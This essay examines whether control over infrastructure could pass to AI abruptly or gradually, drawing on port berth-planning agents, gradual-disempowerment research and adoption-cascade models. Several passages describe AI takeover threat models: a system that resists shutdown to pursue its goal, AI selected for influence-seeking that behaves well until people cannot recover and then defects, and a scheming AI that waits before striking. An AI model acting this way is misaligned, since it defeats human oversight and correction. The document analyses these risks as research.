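# Abrupt and gradual shifts of control through AI in interdependent infrastructure

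## What control means, and what makes a shift abrupt

Modern societies depend on a few large systems that move goods, electricity, data and public services. People have long done the planning for these systems. Dispatchers decide where trucks go, grid operators decide which power stations run, and officials decide which claims come first. Organisations in logistics, defence and government now hand some of this work to AI systems, some of which deal directly with one another. Each handover moves a little authority from people to software, or from many people to the few who own the software. Researchers disagree about whether control over an essential system could shift suddenly, once some condition crosses a critical value, or gradually, over many years.

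The dispute is hard to settle while "control" stays vague. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about loss of control seldom define control first. They define it broadly, as being able to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook lacks control over something that matters to him.

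For infrastructure, a narrower definition of control is easier to check. Control is the ability of a person or institution to direct a system, override its decisions, and replace or stop it at a bearable cost.

### A port that lets software assign the berths

The three tests can give different answers about the same system, as a port shows. Berth planning sets when each ship arrives and leaves, where along the quay it lies and how many cranes work on it, as *SGICT Builds an Optimization-Based System for Daily Berth Planning* describes for a terminal in Shanghai. *Mathematical Programming-Driven Daily Berth Planning in Xiamen Port* (Zhen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that the job is hard because the number of cranes affects how long a ship stays, while the choice of berth limits which cranes can reach it. Planners also have to account for the tide, traffic in the approach channel, and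 the bollards and fenders that hold and cushion each type of ship. Shinkyu Park, an engineer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, says in Arab News' *How AI could ease congestion at Saudi ports* that twenty ships can queue for berths in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, without counting the choices about cranes or trucks.

Park wants AI to advise planners. In his hypothetical example, a model detects that a ship is running ten hours early, predicts that three vessels will need the same berths, and recommends moving one of them or asking one to slow down. "The planner still makes the call," he says. Hassan (2026) likewise argues in *Smarter ports* that the software gives mariners earlier and clearer signals on which to base their judgement. People pass all three tests under this arrangement.

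Qingdao, in eastern China, has gone further. According to People's Daily's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment*, the port's Berth Planning Agent produces a plan within seconds and sends instructions straight to the port's equipment and terminal systems. Planners there used to combine 132 variables by hand and redo the schedule several times a day. The agent went into operation in November 2025, and OhmyNews' *전통적인 항구에 'AI 두뇌'를 탑재하면 생기는 일* (2026), a Korean news site's account of a visit in June, reports that people no longer do this work. So the answer to the first test has changed: the tool decides. (The claims come from the port and from state media, and no outside body seems to have checked them.)

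The power to override is harder to assess. The port puts the agent's "berthing accuracy" at around 80% but does not explain what counts as accurate. If the figure means that one plan in five needs correcting, somebody must still be correcting them, and staff are overriding the agent daily. But when plans go directly to equipment, a supervisor has to catch a bad one after it has gone out, whereas a planner who draws up the schedule herself can change it before anything moves. Park sensibly suggests that ports count how often staff override the AI's recommendations, but a low count would be ambiguous. It could mean that the tool is good, that staff have stopped checking, or that they no longer know enough to disagree.

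The evidence on the third test is mixed for Qingdao. The group that runs the port developed its own terminal and equipment control systems, so it depends less on an outside company's goodwill than a port that rents them. People also still work in a semi-automated yard next to the automated container terminal, which handles containers of non-standard size. But a guide told OhmyNews that the automated terminal employs nine people, six of them on duty at a time, and that they only need to watch the screens. It is unknown whether they could plan by hand. It is also unclear how far the People's Daily and OhmyNews accounts describe the same quay, since People's Daily illustrates the agent with an ore carrier and the nine people work with containers.

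Stopping such a tool could delay ships, and Xiamen gives a rough idea of how long delays can get. Ships there ordinarily wait about 3.4 hours at anchor, but when a typhoon and maintenance work disrupted the port in July and August 2021, delays on busy days averaged 18.6 hours. A terminal that went back to planning by hand might fare much better than that. Still, Zhen and colleagues credit their planning system with raising the terminal's throughput and berth capacity, and once a port has promised that extra capacity to shipping lines, returning to the old method means turning ships away. Switching the tool off therefore becomes more disruptive, even though the same people still have the right to do it.

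A port like this has given up the first kind of control and, as far as anyone can tell, kept the other two. That need not be alarming, because control comes in levels, as Chin and colleagues point out, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A manager can stop placing ships and still run the port, for example. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Embedding AI in Port and Terminal Operations* asks who really has authority over the decisions of agentic AI, meaning AI that makes decisions on someone's behalf. Under these tests, there may be no single answer, because one party can make the decision, a second can reverse it, and a third can end the arrangement.

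### Tools that coordinate people

The berth planner is an AI coordination tool, meaning an AI system that plans, negotiates, allocates or schedules across several people, organisations or machines. It mostly arranges ships and equipment, while other tools would arrange agreements between people. The fullest set of designs for those tools comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle advanced AI. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) gives an overview, and its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gives the details. These designs are proposals, though simple versions of some already exist.

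Fast facilitation is the most readily available. An AI mediator interviews each member of a group of 3 to 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes a next step. It revises the proposal as people approve or complain, but the group still makes the decision.

With automated negotiation, each party briefs an AI delegate. The delegates bargain through a neutral mediating system, which can receive private information without passing it on, and return with a proposal. During the bargaining, a delegate consults the party it represents only when an issue seems important enough and that party's view uncertain enough. This matters for the first test because the software determines which questions a human sees. Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes bargaining does not exist today, and that nobody has solved the problem of making a delegate serve the real interests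 of the party it represents instead of flattering them.

AI arbitration hands the decision itself to an AI. Parties write a clause into their contract that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator, which gathers evidence, rules, and where possible carries out the remedy at once, for instance by releasing money held in escrow. Parties can pay a small fee for a second automated review or larger fees for review by human auditors, with the courts as a last resort. Human appeal in this design "exists but is rarely needed". People therefore keep the override, but whether they can use it in practice depends on the fee. The third test could become harder to pass as the tool spreads, because a firm can refuse the clause while few contracts contain it, but would have to turn down the business if nearly all do.

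Confidential monitoring is the most demanding of the four. Two organisations hire an AI auditor, which reads all of one organisation's records, answers agreed questions for the other, and then deletes the data. This could make agreements possible between organisations that would never open their files to each other. It also means that the organisation receiving the answers can reject them but cannot check them against the records.

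Forethought acknowledges that tools for coordinating in secret could help people fix prices, run crime rings and even plot coups, and that AI companies could use them to collude against everyone else. It still expects that speeding up some versions would do more good than harm, partly because better coordination would help the rest of society resist such schemes, and partly because it thinks somebody will build the tools anyway. It calls the overall balance an open question.

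In cases of this kind, control can pass from one group of people to another rather than from humans to machines. The software in a price-fixing ring may work exactly as its users intend. Members of the ring can direct it, override it and switch it off, but their customers cannot.

### Two meanings of abrupt

"Abrupt" has two senses that are easy to confuse, but a change can be abrupt in one sense without being abrupt in the other. A change is abrupt in time if it finishes before those affected can notice and respond. A change is abrupt in a parameter if a small difference in some condition, such as a price or the share of organisations that have adopted a tool, produces a large difference in the outcome.

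The logistic curve, a standard description of how new technologies spread, makes the first sense concrete. Let $p$ be the share of organisations that have adopted a tool. Adoption is slow when few have it, because there are few examples to follow, and slow again near the end, because few holdouts remain:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = r\,p\,(1-p)$$

Here $r$ sets the pace. Under this rule the odds of adoption, $p/(1-p)$, grow exponentially, in proportion to $e^{rt}$. At 10% adoption the odds are 1/9 and at 90% they are 9, so between those two points they multiply by 81. The time this takes is

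$$T = \frac{\ln 81}{r} \approx \frac{4.4}{r}$$

Going from 10% to 90% takes nearly nine years if $r$ is 0.5 a year, and about thirteen months if $r$ is 4 a year. Both curves are smooth and have the same shape, differing only in the scale of the time axis.

Whether either curve counts as sudden depends on who has to respond. Suppose a transport ministry needs two years to study a new tool and bring a rule into force, and starts when adoption stands at 10%. On the slow curve, adoption has reached about 23% when the rule arrives, and most of the industry has yet to choose. On the fast curve, it has passed 99%. A single company that can review and cancel a purchase in one month is in a different position. Even on the fast curve, adoption rises only from 10% to about 13% in that month, so the shift is not abrupt for the company. Chin and colleagues count insufficient "reaction time" among the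 ways a person or group can lose control, and this is the ministry's problem on the fast curve.

Starting earlier helps, but on the fast curve a ministry that began work at 1% would still be too late. The climb from 1% to 10%, when a tool is still a novelty, takes almost five years on the slow curve and about seven months on the fast one.

The logistic curve is a simplification. It assumes a constant pace and eventual adoption by everyone. It also measures adoption, which can happen without a transfer of control. For example, 90% of ports could use berth-planning software and still leave the decision to a human planner, as Park recommends.

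Nothing in the example is abrupt in a parameter. Raise $r$ from 4 to 4.1 and the thirteen months shrink by about ten days. For the other sense of the word, imagine fifty identical terminals, each of which buys whichever is cheaper, a planning desk or an AI tool. While the tool costs 1% more than the desk, nobody buys it. When it costs 1% less, everybody wants it. A tiny change in price has flipped the whole industry. But if the terminals have up to ten years left on their existing contracts, the switch will take a decade, and anyone who watches will see it coming. (Real terminals differ in their costs and copy one another, which can blur a jump like this or sharpen it.)

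The two senses of "abrupt" call for different precautions. Responding faster helps when a shift happens quickly. It may not help when a small change in a parameter causes a large shift, and past experience is misleading in that case. The terminals' suppliers could have cut the price several times with no effect, and they would have had no reason to expect the next cut to be different.

### Thresholds, hysteresis and interdependent networks

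The price at which the terminals switch is a threshold, meaning the value of a condition at which a system's outcome changes in kind or by a jump. Ports also have physical thresholds. As Zhen and colleagues note, a ship that lies deep in the water can use some approach channels only at high tide. A few centimetres of water can therefore determine whether it sails or waits. This effect is easy to reverse, because a ship held back by low water can sail once the water rises to the same level again.

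Many changes persist after their cause is undone, because the threshold for reversing them differs from the one that triggered them. This property is called hysteresis. Park observes that experienced port staff know safety rules that hardly anyone writes down, for example that a ship with hazardous cargo should not berth beside certain other vessels. Suppose a terminal dismisses its planners when the AI tool becomes cheaper than they are. If the tool's price later returns to its original level, the terminal will probably keep the tool, because it would now have to find new planners and teach them rules that nobody recorded. The price would have to rise a good deal further before rehiring planners made sense.

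Networks are interdependent when parts of one cannot work unless parts of another do. Power and communications are the usual example. A grid operator needs data links to control its equipment, and the data links need electricity, so a fault in either network can spread to the other and back. A port's planning software needs both electricity and data links.

An ordinary knock-on delay is different. At the old inner harbour of Incheon, in South Korea, ships enter through a lock. Blueconomy's *Con l'IA il porto di Incheon ottimizza l'uso delle chiuse* explains that an unexpected delay of twenty minutes can block the chamber and hold up every ship in the queue. Captains' estimates of their arrival times were off by 18.8 minutes on average, and an AI forecast cut that error to 4.5 minutes in a trial. The delay travels down a single line of ships, and the lock does not depend on those ships to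 keep working, however long the queue grows.

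## Sudden, gradual and mixed accounts of losing control to AI

A port that hands its berth planning to software can still take the work back, with some trouble. Several researchers disagree about what would happen if most of a society handed over its work in the same way. Some expect people to lose control gradually, with no single event to mark the loss. Others expect the gradual change to end in a sudden break. In an older line of thought, one very capable AI system seizes power without a gradual change beforehand.

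### When the economy and the state no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account without a break. Gradual disempowerment is the erosion of human influence over society's main systems through many small replacements of people by AI. "Alignment" usually describes how far an AI system does what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to economies, cultures and states as well. Their argument runs roughly like this:

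1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes that need, and anyone who refuses to use it loses ground to competitors.
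4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will collect the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others, since money buys political influence and politics shapes markets.
6. People therefore end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system ever tries to take power.

Most of the argument rests on the claim that society's need for human work protects people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because firms need their work. Governments also depend on people. A government that lives on taxes has to keep its citizens productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to consider that they may refuse orders. Kulveit and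 colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, in that ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them, but this would not limit an ideology that AI systems kept alive.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems would correct each other, as when a state regulates a market, because the same influence can work in either direction. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

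This argument does not require a jump, although what people notice could still change abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which AI takes over more and more tasks until it does them all. Wages in the model rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers who judged their prospects by their pay would have no warning.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson (2025) thinks the economic part of the argument fails as it stands. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are human. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few hands, which would be bad for nearly everyone else but would still leave some humans in control. He accepts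 that all humans could lose power even if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

In the discussion beneath the notes, a co-author of the paper replies that owning something in name is different from controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in raising or spending the money. David Duvenaud, another co-author, made a similar point in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats, he said, owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

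Another participant in the discussion objects to the royal example because Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way with those precedents in mind. That is closer to a few violent breaks followed by peaceful surrender. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual loss, because their position weakened as wealth grew elsewhere.

A simpler reply to Davidson is that being able to earn a wage gives people security. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. If everyone lived on capital or state payments, a single failure to protect property would do much more damage than it does now.

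Another fair objection is that ordinary citizens have never had much control over the state, yet have usually survived. Even very bad governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their people. But those governments needed their people to farm, fight and pay taxes, so we can infer little from their record about governments that would not need them. This need also limits the danger, because people keep some leverage as long as AI leaves important work for them to do. Dockworkers, for example, can close a quay by striking, but that threat weakens as machines take over more of their jobs.

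### Small harms and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the sudden route "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one. Both end in existential catastrophe, meaning humanity dies out or declines beyond recovery.

The decisive route starts with a single AI system that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with human survival. The usual example is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, factories and energy and stops people from switching it off, because all of this helps with nearly any goal. Each gain makes the next one easier. Modern infrastructure connects almost everything, so the system can reach whatever it needs and take control quickly.

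On the accumulative route, many AI systems each do limited damage, for instance by spreading false news, helping criminals break into household devices or putting people out of work. These harms reinforce one another through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and society becomes steadily less able to repair itself. Once it is weak enough, a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

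On the accumulative route, society weakens over years, with partial recoveries along the way, and then collapses suddenly. The outcome also depends sharply on one parameter, how sturdy the society is, since the same shock would have done little harm to a slightly sturdier society.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated news has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets, and distrust turns into riots. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

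This scenario is a poor test of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from accumulated weakness. A better test would be a shock that society could absorb in 2025 but not in 2040. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold lies and suggests using simulations to refine the hypothesis.

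Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without taking humanity with them. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but weaker evidence for collapse without recovery, because most of those economies recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small interacting harms, and answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for careful monitoring. This explains why monitoring would be valuable, but not whether it is feasible.

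### Slow drift, then a break

In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) names a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as a forerunner of the gradual view. Collins mentions the slow half of Christiano's scenario, in which human reasoning can no longer compete with AI, but not the other half, which is a sudden break.

The slow half begins with trial and error, which works best for goals that people can measure quickly and which AI makes much more powerful. Many things people care about are hard to measure, so they have to give the AI a substitute. A transport ministry that wants freight to serve the country well might reward tonnes moved per hour. As the AI gets better at raising that number, it becomes a worse measure of how well freight serves the country. Officials correct the measure for a while, until the corrections become so complicated that they need AI for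 those too. Society ends up on a course that nobody chose, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The break depends on a further claim, that developers could unknowingly select AI systems that tend to gain influence, whatever their designers intended. Such systems would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. They would remain useful and well behaved for as long as misbehaviour would reduce their influence. That would change once society depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then start a run of failures that would leave people facing systems too capable to remove.

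Christiano also describes a quieter version. Armies, police forces and ministries automate until a leader's authority depends on machinery with many parts. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. His attempt to respond fails for the same reason. By the three tests of control, the general had probably lost the power to direct and override some time before. That loss could have taken years, even though he discovered it suddenly.

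The scenario describes what would happen if people failed to make AI do what they intend, but Christiano's median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also conceded that the slow half might look brief to an onlooker, so "slow" here may mean years rather than generations.

Critics of the scenario point out that the most influential AI systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. They would have reason to police one another, much as heads of government do not all launch coups on the same day. This is a good objection, but incentives can change. A system might expect people to take its influence back eventually, or expect to gain more in the confusion than by cooperating. During China's warlord era, many military commanders seized territory without any binding agreement. Whether AI systems could act together depends largely on how powerful each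 one is. Systems about as powerful as today's companies would struggle to do so against opposition, while those as powerful as countries might manage it fairly easily.

The complaint that the scenario is vague is harder to answer. The scenario leaves open whether the failing systems have to include armies or power grids, how closely they must cooperate, and what separates a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one. Christiano defends the vagueness by arguing that any precise forecast of a catastrophe is almost certain to be wrong. That is true, but it does not help anyone decide which systems to protect. A worldwide failure of berth planners would leave ships waiting at anchor, but a simultaneous failure of grid control would be far more serious.

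### Why people might not stop it

All of these accounts have to explain why people would not step in while they still could. One explanation is a disempowerment spiral, in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. Organised crime can take over a city this way. Frightened witnesses stay silent, so prosecutors know less. Residents stop trusting one another and cannot organise. Bribed police officers fail to make arrests. The weak response lets the gang grow, which weakens the response further.

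The argument has three premises. First, to stop a threat, people need to be able to reason about it, coordinate and act. Second, the threat damages at least one of these abilities. Third, the damage lets the threat grow faster than people can restore those abilities. If all three hold, there is a point of no return, usually well before any visible collapse.

A small model shows how this can happen. Let $D$ be the share of its capacity to respond that a society has lost. The loss grows at a rate $g$ if nobody responds. A response at full strength would reverse it at a rate $r$, but only the remaining share, $1-D$, is available:

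$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D\,\bigl[g - r\,(1-D)\bigr]$$

The loss shrinks while $D$ is below $1 - g/r$ and grows once it is above. With invented rates of $g = 0.3$ and $r = 0.5$ a year, the threshold is 0.4, so the society passes the point of no return with 60% of its capacity intact. It recovers from a 39% loss, but not from a 41% loss unless help comes from outside. The outcome changes abruptly at the threshold, but the decline itself is gradual. The loss takes about ten and a half years to grow from 41% to 50%, then only about five more to reach 90%.

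*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies similar reasoning to infrastructure. MIRI wants humanity to agree to stop building ever more powerful AI, though the essay represents only its author's views. The essay assumes that people connect the best available AI to everything because it works, that each generation of AI is harder to unplug, and that unplugging it would take an agreement nobody can reach in time. It concludes that a dangerous AI would not need to seize the power grid or the financial system, since people would already have handed them over.

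The essay describes two investment firms that use equally good AI. One studies each recommendation before trading, and the other trades at once. The second earns far more because it can make many more trades. This is convincing if, as the example assumes, the AI reliably beats human traders. A firm whose AI made expensive mistakes would gain from checking its recommendations.

The argument that AI would be hard to unplug is stronger. Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving one hundred lives a week to saving two hundred. If it later removed the AI, it would only return to its old performance, but the public would see a hundred avoidable deaths every week. The hospital would still have the right to remove the AI, but those deaths would make doing so unbearable. MIRI gives a much milder example from history. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the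 nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. But this was a tribute, and people might accept much more disruption in an emergency if they believed in the danger.

There is some reason to think that institutions would respond, because even those that seem inattentive can act forcefully once something harms them. Few people took airport security seriously before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and afterwards the US government arguably did too much. Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to study it and respond, with help from AI. That would make early work on the problem less urgent.

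But September 11 was a single, visible event that left the government able to act. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an event, and a large enough sudden failure might leave no one able to respond. Christiano also notes that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve as a warning. A forceful response can also shift control instead of restoring it, as when governments expanded their surveillance powers after 2001. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about any plan to give the state more power in order to protect people from AI.

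Another objection is that an AI that does intend to take over would be foolish to go slowly, because people distrust AI and would react to a visible grab for power. It would do better to behave well and then strike suddenly, using its speed against governments that take weeks to decide anything. This is a good argument against a deliberately slow takeover, but the gradual accounts do not require a plan. A sudden strike could also follow a slow build-up, since years of growing dependence would make the strike easier. European conquest in the Americas and India took centuries as a whole, but some of the decisive campaigns were short. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual loss of control as the course events would take if nothing faster and more dramatic happened first.

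### What a jump would require

Apart from the decisive route, these accounts agree that AI takes over work because it is useful, that people become less able to do without it, and that most of the steps look harmless. They disagree about what then causes the loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the build-up is enough, Kasirzadeh adds a trigger, and Christiano adds AI systems whose behaviour changes once people cannot recover. Evidence that organisations are adopting AI quickly therefore does little to settle the dispute. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the related point that people who let AI write all of their code have not necessarily lost power.

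The gradual account also has demanding premises. AI has to replace people in nearly all the work that gives them leverage, and its owners have to lose control too. Otherwise, the result is the concentration of power that Davidson expects. Davidson also suspects that the half-aligned AI this account needs may not last. If AI systems are reliable enough to help researchers improve their successors, each generation could be better than the last, but if they are slightly less reliable, the effort could stall. This would also be an abrupt shift, and it could favour human control.

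A sudden collapse of essential systems would need the following to be true:

1. Many of the systems rely on AI at the same time for decisions that cannot wait.
2. Their failures coincide, because they share a model, a supplier or a source of power, or because they react to one another.
3. Fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, plans and equipment needed to run a system without the AI tool, has fallen below what an emergency would demand.
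4. Each failure causes enough further failures to keep the process going.
5. The process moves faster than the people who could interrupt it.

Christiano's version also requires AI systems that seek influence and can act at the same moment. A jump in adoption requires only that each organisation's decision to adopt gives others a strong enough reason to follow. It can happen even if nothing breaks and no AI system has goals of its own.

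## How one organisation's adoption pushes the next

The fifty terminals imagined earlier all switched because the price changed, regardless of what the others did, but real organisations usually do care what others do. If a large shipping line starts to book berths only through an AI tool, a port without the tool becomes harder to deal with, even though the line did not intend to pressure anyone. This is an adoption externality, a gain or loss that one party's adoption causes to others, which can make them more willing to adopt. If the pressure passes from one organisation to the next, the result is an adoption cascade, in which each adoption gives others a reason to adopt.

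### A crowd of one hundred

The standard model of a cascade comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He illustrated it with riots but meant it for any yes-or-no decision whose drawbacks and benefits depend on how many others make it, such as joining a strike or adopting an innovation. Each party has a threshold, the share of the group that must have joined before that party will. The distribution of these thresholds determines whether the group also has a threshold at which its behaviour jumps.

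The calculation goes like this:

1. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the group whose individual threshold is $x$ or lower.
2. Let $x_t$ be the share that has joined by round $t$.
3. In the next round, everyone whose individual threshold is $x_t$ or lower will have joined, so

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$$

4. The process stops at a fixed point, a share for which $F(x) = x$, because nobody who is still outside has seen enough others join.

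In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others they must see rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

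Chance alone can produce such gaps. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where individual thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% will contain one starter and nobody willing to join second. More than half of the crowds will therefore have at most one rioter, although the city's overall mix of thresholds would lead everyone to join. Two industries with the same attitudes to an AI tool could differ in the same way, so we could infer little about one from a failed launch in the other.

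This extreme sensitivity depends partly on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the crowd nears their threshold, so people sometimes join too early, hold back too long or drop out again. An average error rate of about 3% removed most of the unpredictability, because someone usually joined by mistake and filled the gap. Among organisations, such a mistake might be a pilot project that a manager starts out of curiosity. Errors reduced unpredictability more in larger groups, so the missing-person example probably applies better to a dozen ports than to ten thousand hauliers.

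The final number of rioters can jump even without a gap in the thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, keeping the average threshold at 25% and increasing the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2 percentage points, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100, and with still more spread it declined towards 50. The jump occurs because a wider spread gives more people very low thresholds. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 0.6% of the crowd would join without seeing anyone else do so, and with 12.2 points about 2% would. Those few extra starters are just enough to set off the people whose thresholds are nearer the average. A survey that measured only the average threshold would miss the difference.

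### What a falling price does

Individual thresholds are not fixed traits. They depend on the situation, including what the tool costs. Suppose that an organisation saves $v$ a year by using a coordination tool on its own, and gains a further $g$ if everyone it deals with uses the tool too. If a share $x$ of them do, it adopts when

$$v + g\,x \ge c$$

where $c$ is the yearly price. Its individual threshold is therefore $(c - v)/g$, which falls as the price falls.

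The figures in this example are invented. Organisations save an average of €50,000 a year by using the tool when no others use it, and these savings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €12,000. Universal adoption would be worth a further €100,000 a year to each organisation. Organisations can cancel at any time, and they decide whether to do so by the same rule they use to adopt. The table shows the share of organisations using the tool once adoption has settled at each price, first as the price falls and then as it rises again.

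| Yearly price | Adopters as the price falls | Adopters as the price rises again |
|---|---|---|
| €126,000 | almost none | almost none |
| €125,000 | almost none | 96% |
| €85,000 | 0.2% | almost all |
| €80,000 | 0.7% | almost all |
| €77,000 | 1.8% | almost all |
| €75,000 | 4% | almost all |
| €74,000 | almost all | almost all |

A price cut of €10,000, from €85,000 to €75,000, persuades fewer than one organisation in twenty. The next €1,000 persuades nearly all the rest.

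The fixed points of $F$ explain why. At €75,000 there are three. Those at 4% and close to 100% adoption are stable, because small disturbances at either level die away. The third, just under 9%, is unstable. If a subsidy, for example, pushed adoption above it, adoption would climb to the top without further help, but from anywhere below it adoption would return to 4%. As the price falls, the stable point at 4% moves up and the unstable one moves down, until they meet at about 6%, when the price is roughly €74,700. Below that price neither exists, and adoption climbs until it is close to 100%. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, describe the same event in materials under load, where a long-stable state disappears and forces a rapid reorganisation. The economist Thomas Schelling had also found that a smooth distribution of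 preferences can have several stable points, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

As with the terminals, the jump can happen gradually. At €74,000, adoption takes seven rounds to rise from 4% to 10%, then reaches 12%, 16%, 26%, 56% and more than 99% in the next five. A round is the time an organisation takes to see what its partners have done and act on it. The whole change takes a year if organisations decide monthly, and twelve years if they decide only when setting annual budgets.

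If the price rises back to €85,000, almost every organisation keeps the tool, although almost none had it at that price when the price was falling. Adoption would not collapse until the price rose above €125,000. This hysteresis has a different cause from the one at the terminal that dismissed its planners. Here no organisation has lost staff or skill, and each keeps the tool because the others do. An average organisation paying €85,000 would be €65,000 a year worse off if it alone gave up the tool, even with its fallback capacity intact.

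None of this happens if organisations differ enough from one another. With a normal distribution, a jump is possible only where the curve $F$ is somewhere steeper than the diagonal, which means

$$\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} > 1$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of what organisations save by using the tool alone. In words, the gain from everyone else's adoption must be more than about 2.5 times that standard deviation. In the example it is more than eight times. If $\sigma$ were €80,000 instead of €12,000, each €1,000 off the price would add at most about one percentage point to adoption, all the way from bottom to top, and a price rise would undo it along the same path.

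Krueger and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of a bundle of fibres. When one fibre snaps, the others carry its load. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first breaks can break the whole bundle at once. If their strengths vary widely, damage accumulates gradually, because strong fibres take on the load of weak ones. In these models, a little more diversity can supply the starters that a cascade lacks, as it did in Granovetter's crowd, but a great deal of diversity prevents the abrupt shift altogether.

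### Why a better tool can stall, and a worse one can win

The table also shows that a tool can go almost unused even when everyone would gain from it. At €80,000, universal adoption would leave the average organisation €70,000 a year better off, yet adoption stays below 1%. Macy and Evtushenko describe an extreme case in which every member of a group would join after seeing just one other do so, but nobody will go first. They would all wait indefinitely despite wanting the same thing.

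The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this kind of failure excess inertia. In their 1985 model, firms choose between keeping an old standard and moving to a new one. Each firm knows how keen it is to switch but not how keen the others are. A very keen firm switches first and counts on the rest to follow. A mildly keen firm would follow but will not lead, because it might end up alone on the new standard. If all the firms are mildly keen, they all stay where they are, and each is worse off than if they had moved together. If they had known one another's preferences, they would have switched.

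Kikuchi (2026) points out in *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* that banks face this problem with payment systems. A new platform is useful to a bank only if the banks it exchanges payments with have joined, and they are waiting for the same reason. A long stall in adoption is therefore poor evidence that a tool does not work or that managers distrust it. It is also poor evidence that a cascade of adoption will follow, since tools that do not work stall too.

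Firms in this position lack a way to discover that they agree. A trade association can provide one by collecting promises that take effect only if enough members sign. The AI mediators that Forethought proposes are meant to find such agreements quickly, so they could reduce one of the main obstacles to the spread of similar AI tools.

When two new technologies compete, positive feedback can also settle which of them wins. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, set out the model of this process that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in the 1980s. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Some naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B, but each also values a technology more if more people already have it. Take the buyers who prefer B. They value B itself at $b$ and A at $a$, and each earlier buyer adds $s$ to a technology's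 appeal. They will nevertheless choose A once its lead is large enough:

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b - a}{s}$$

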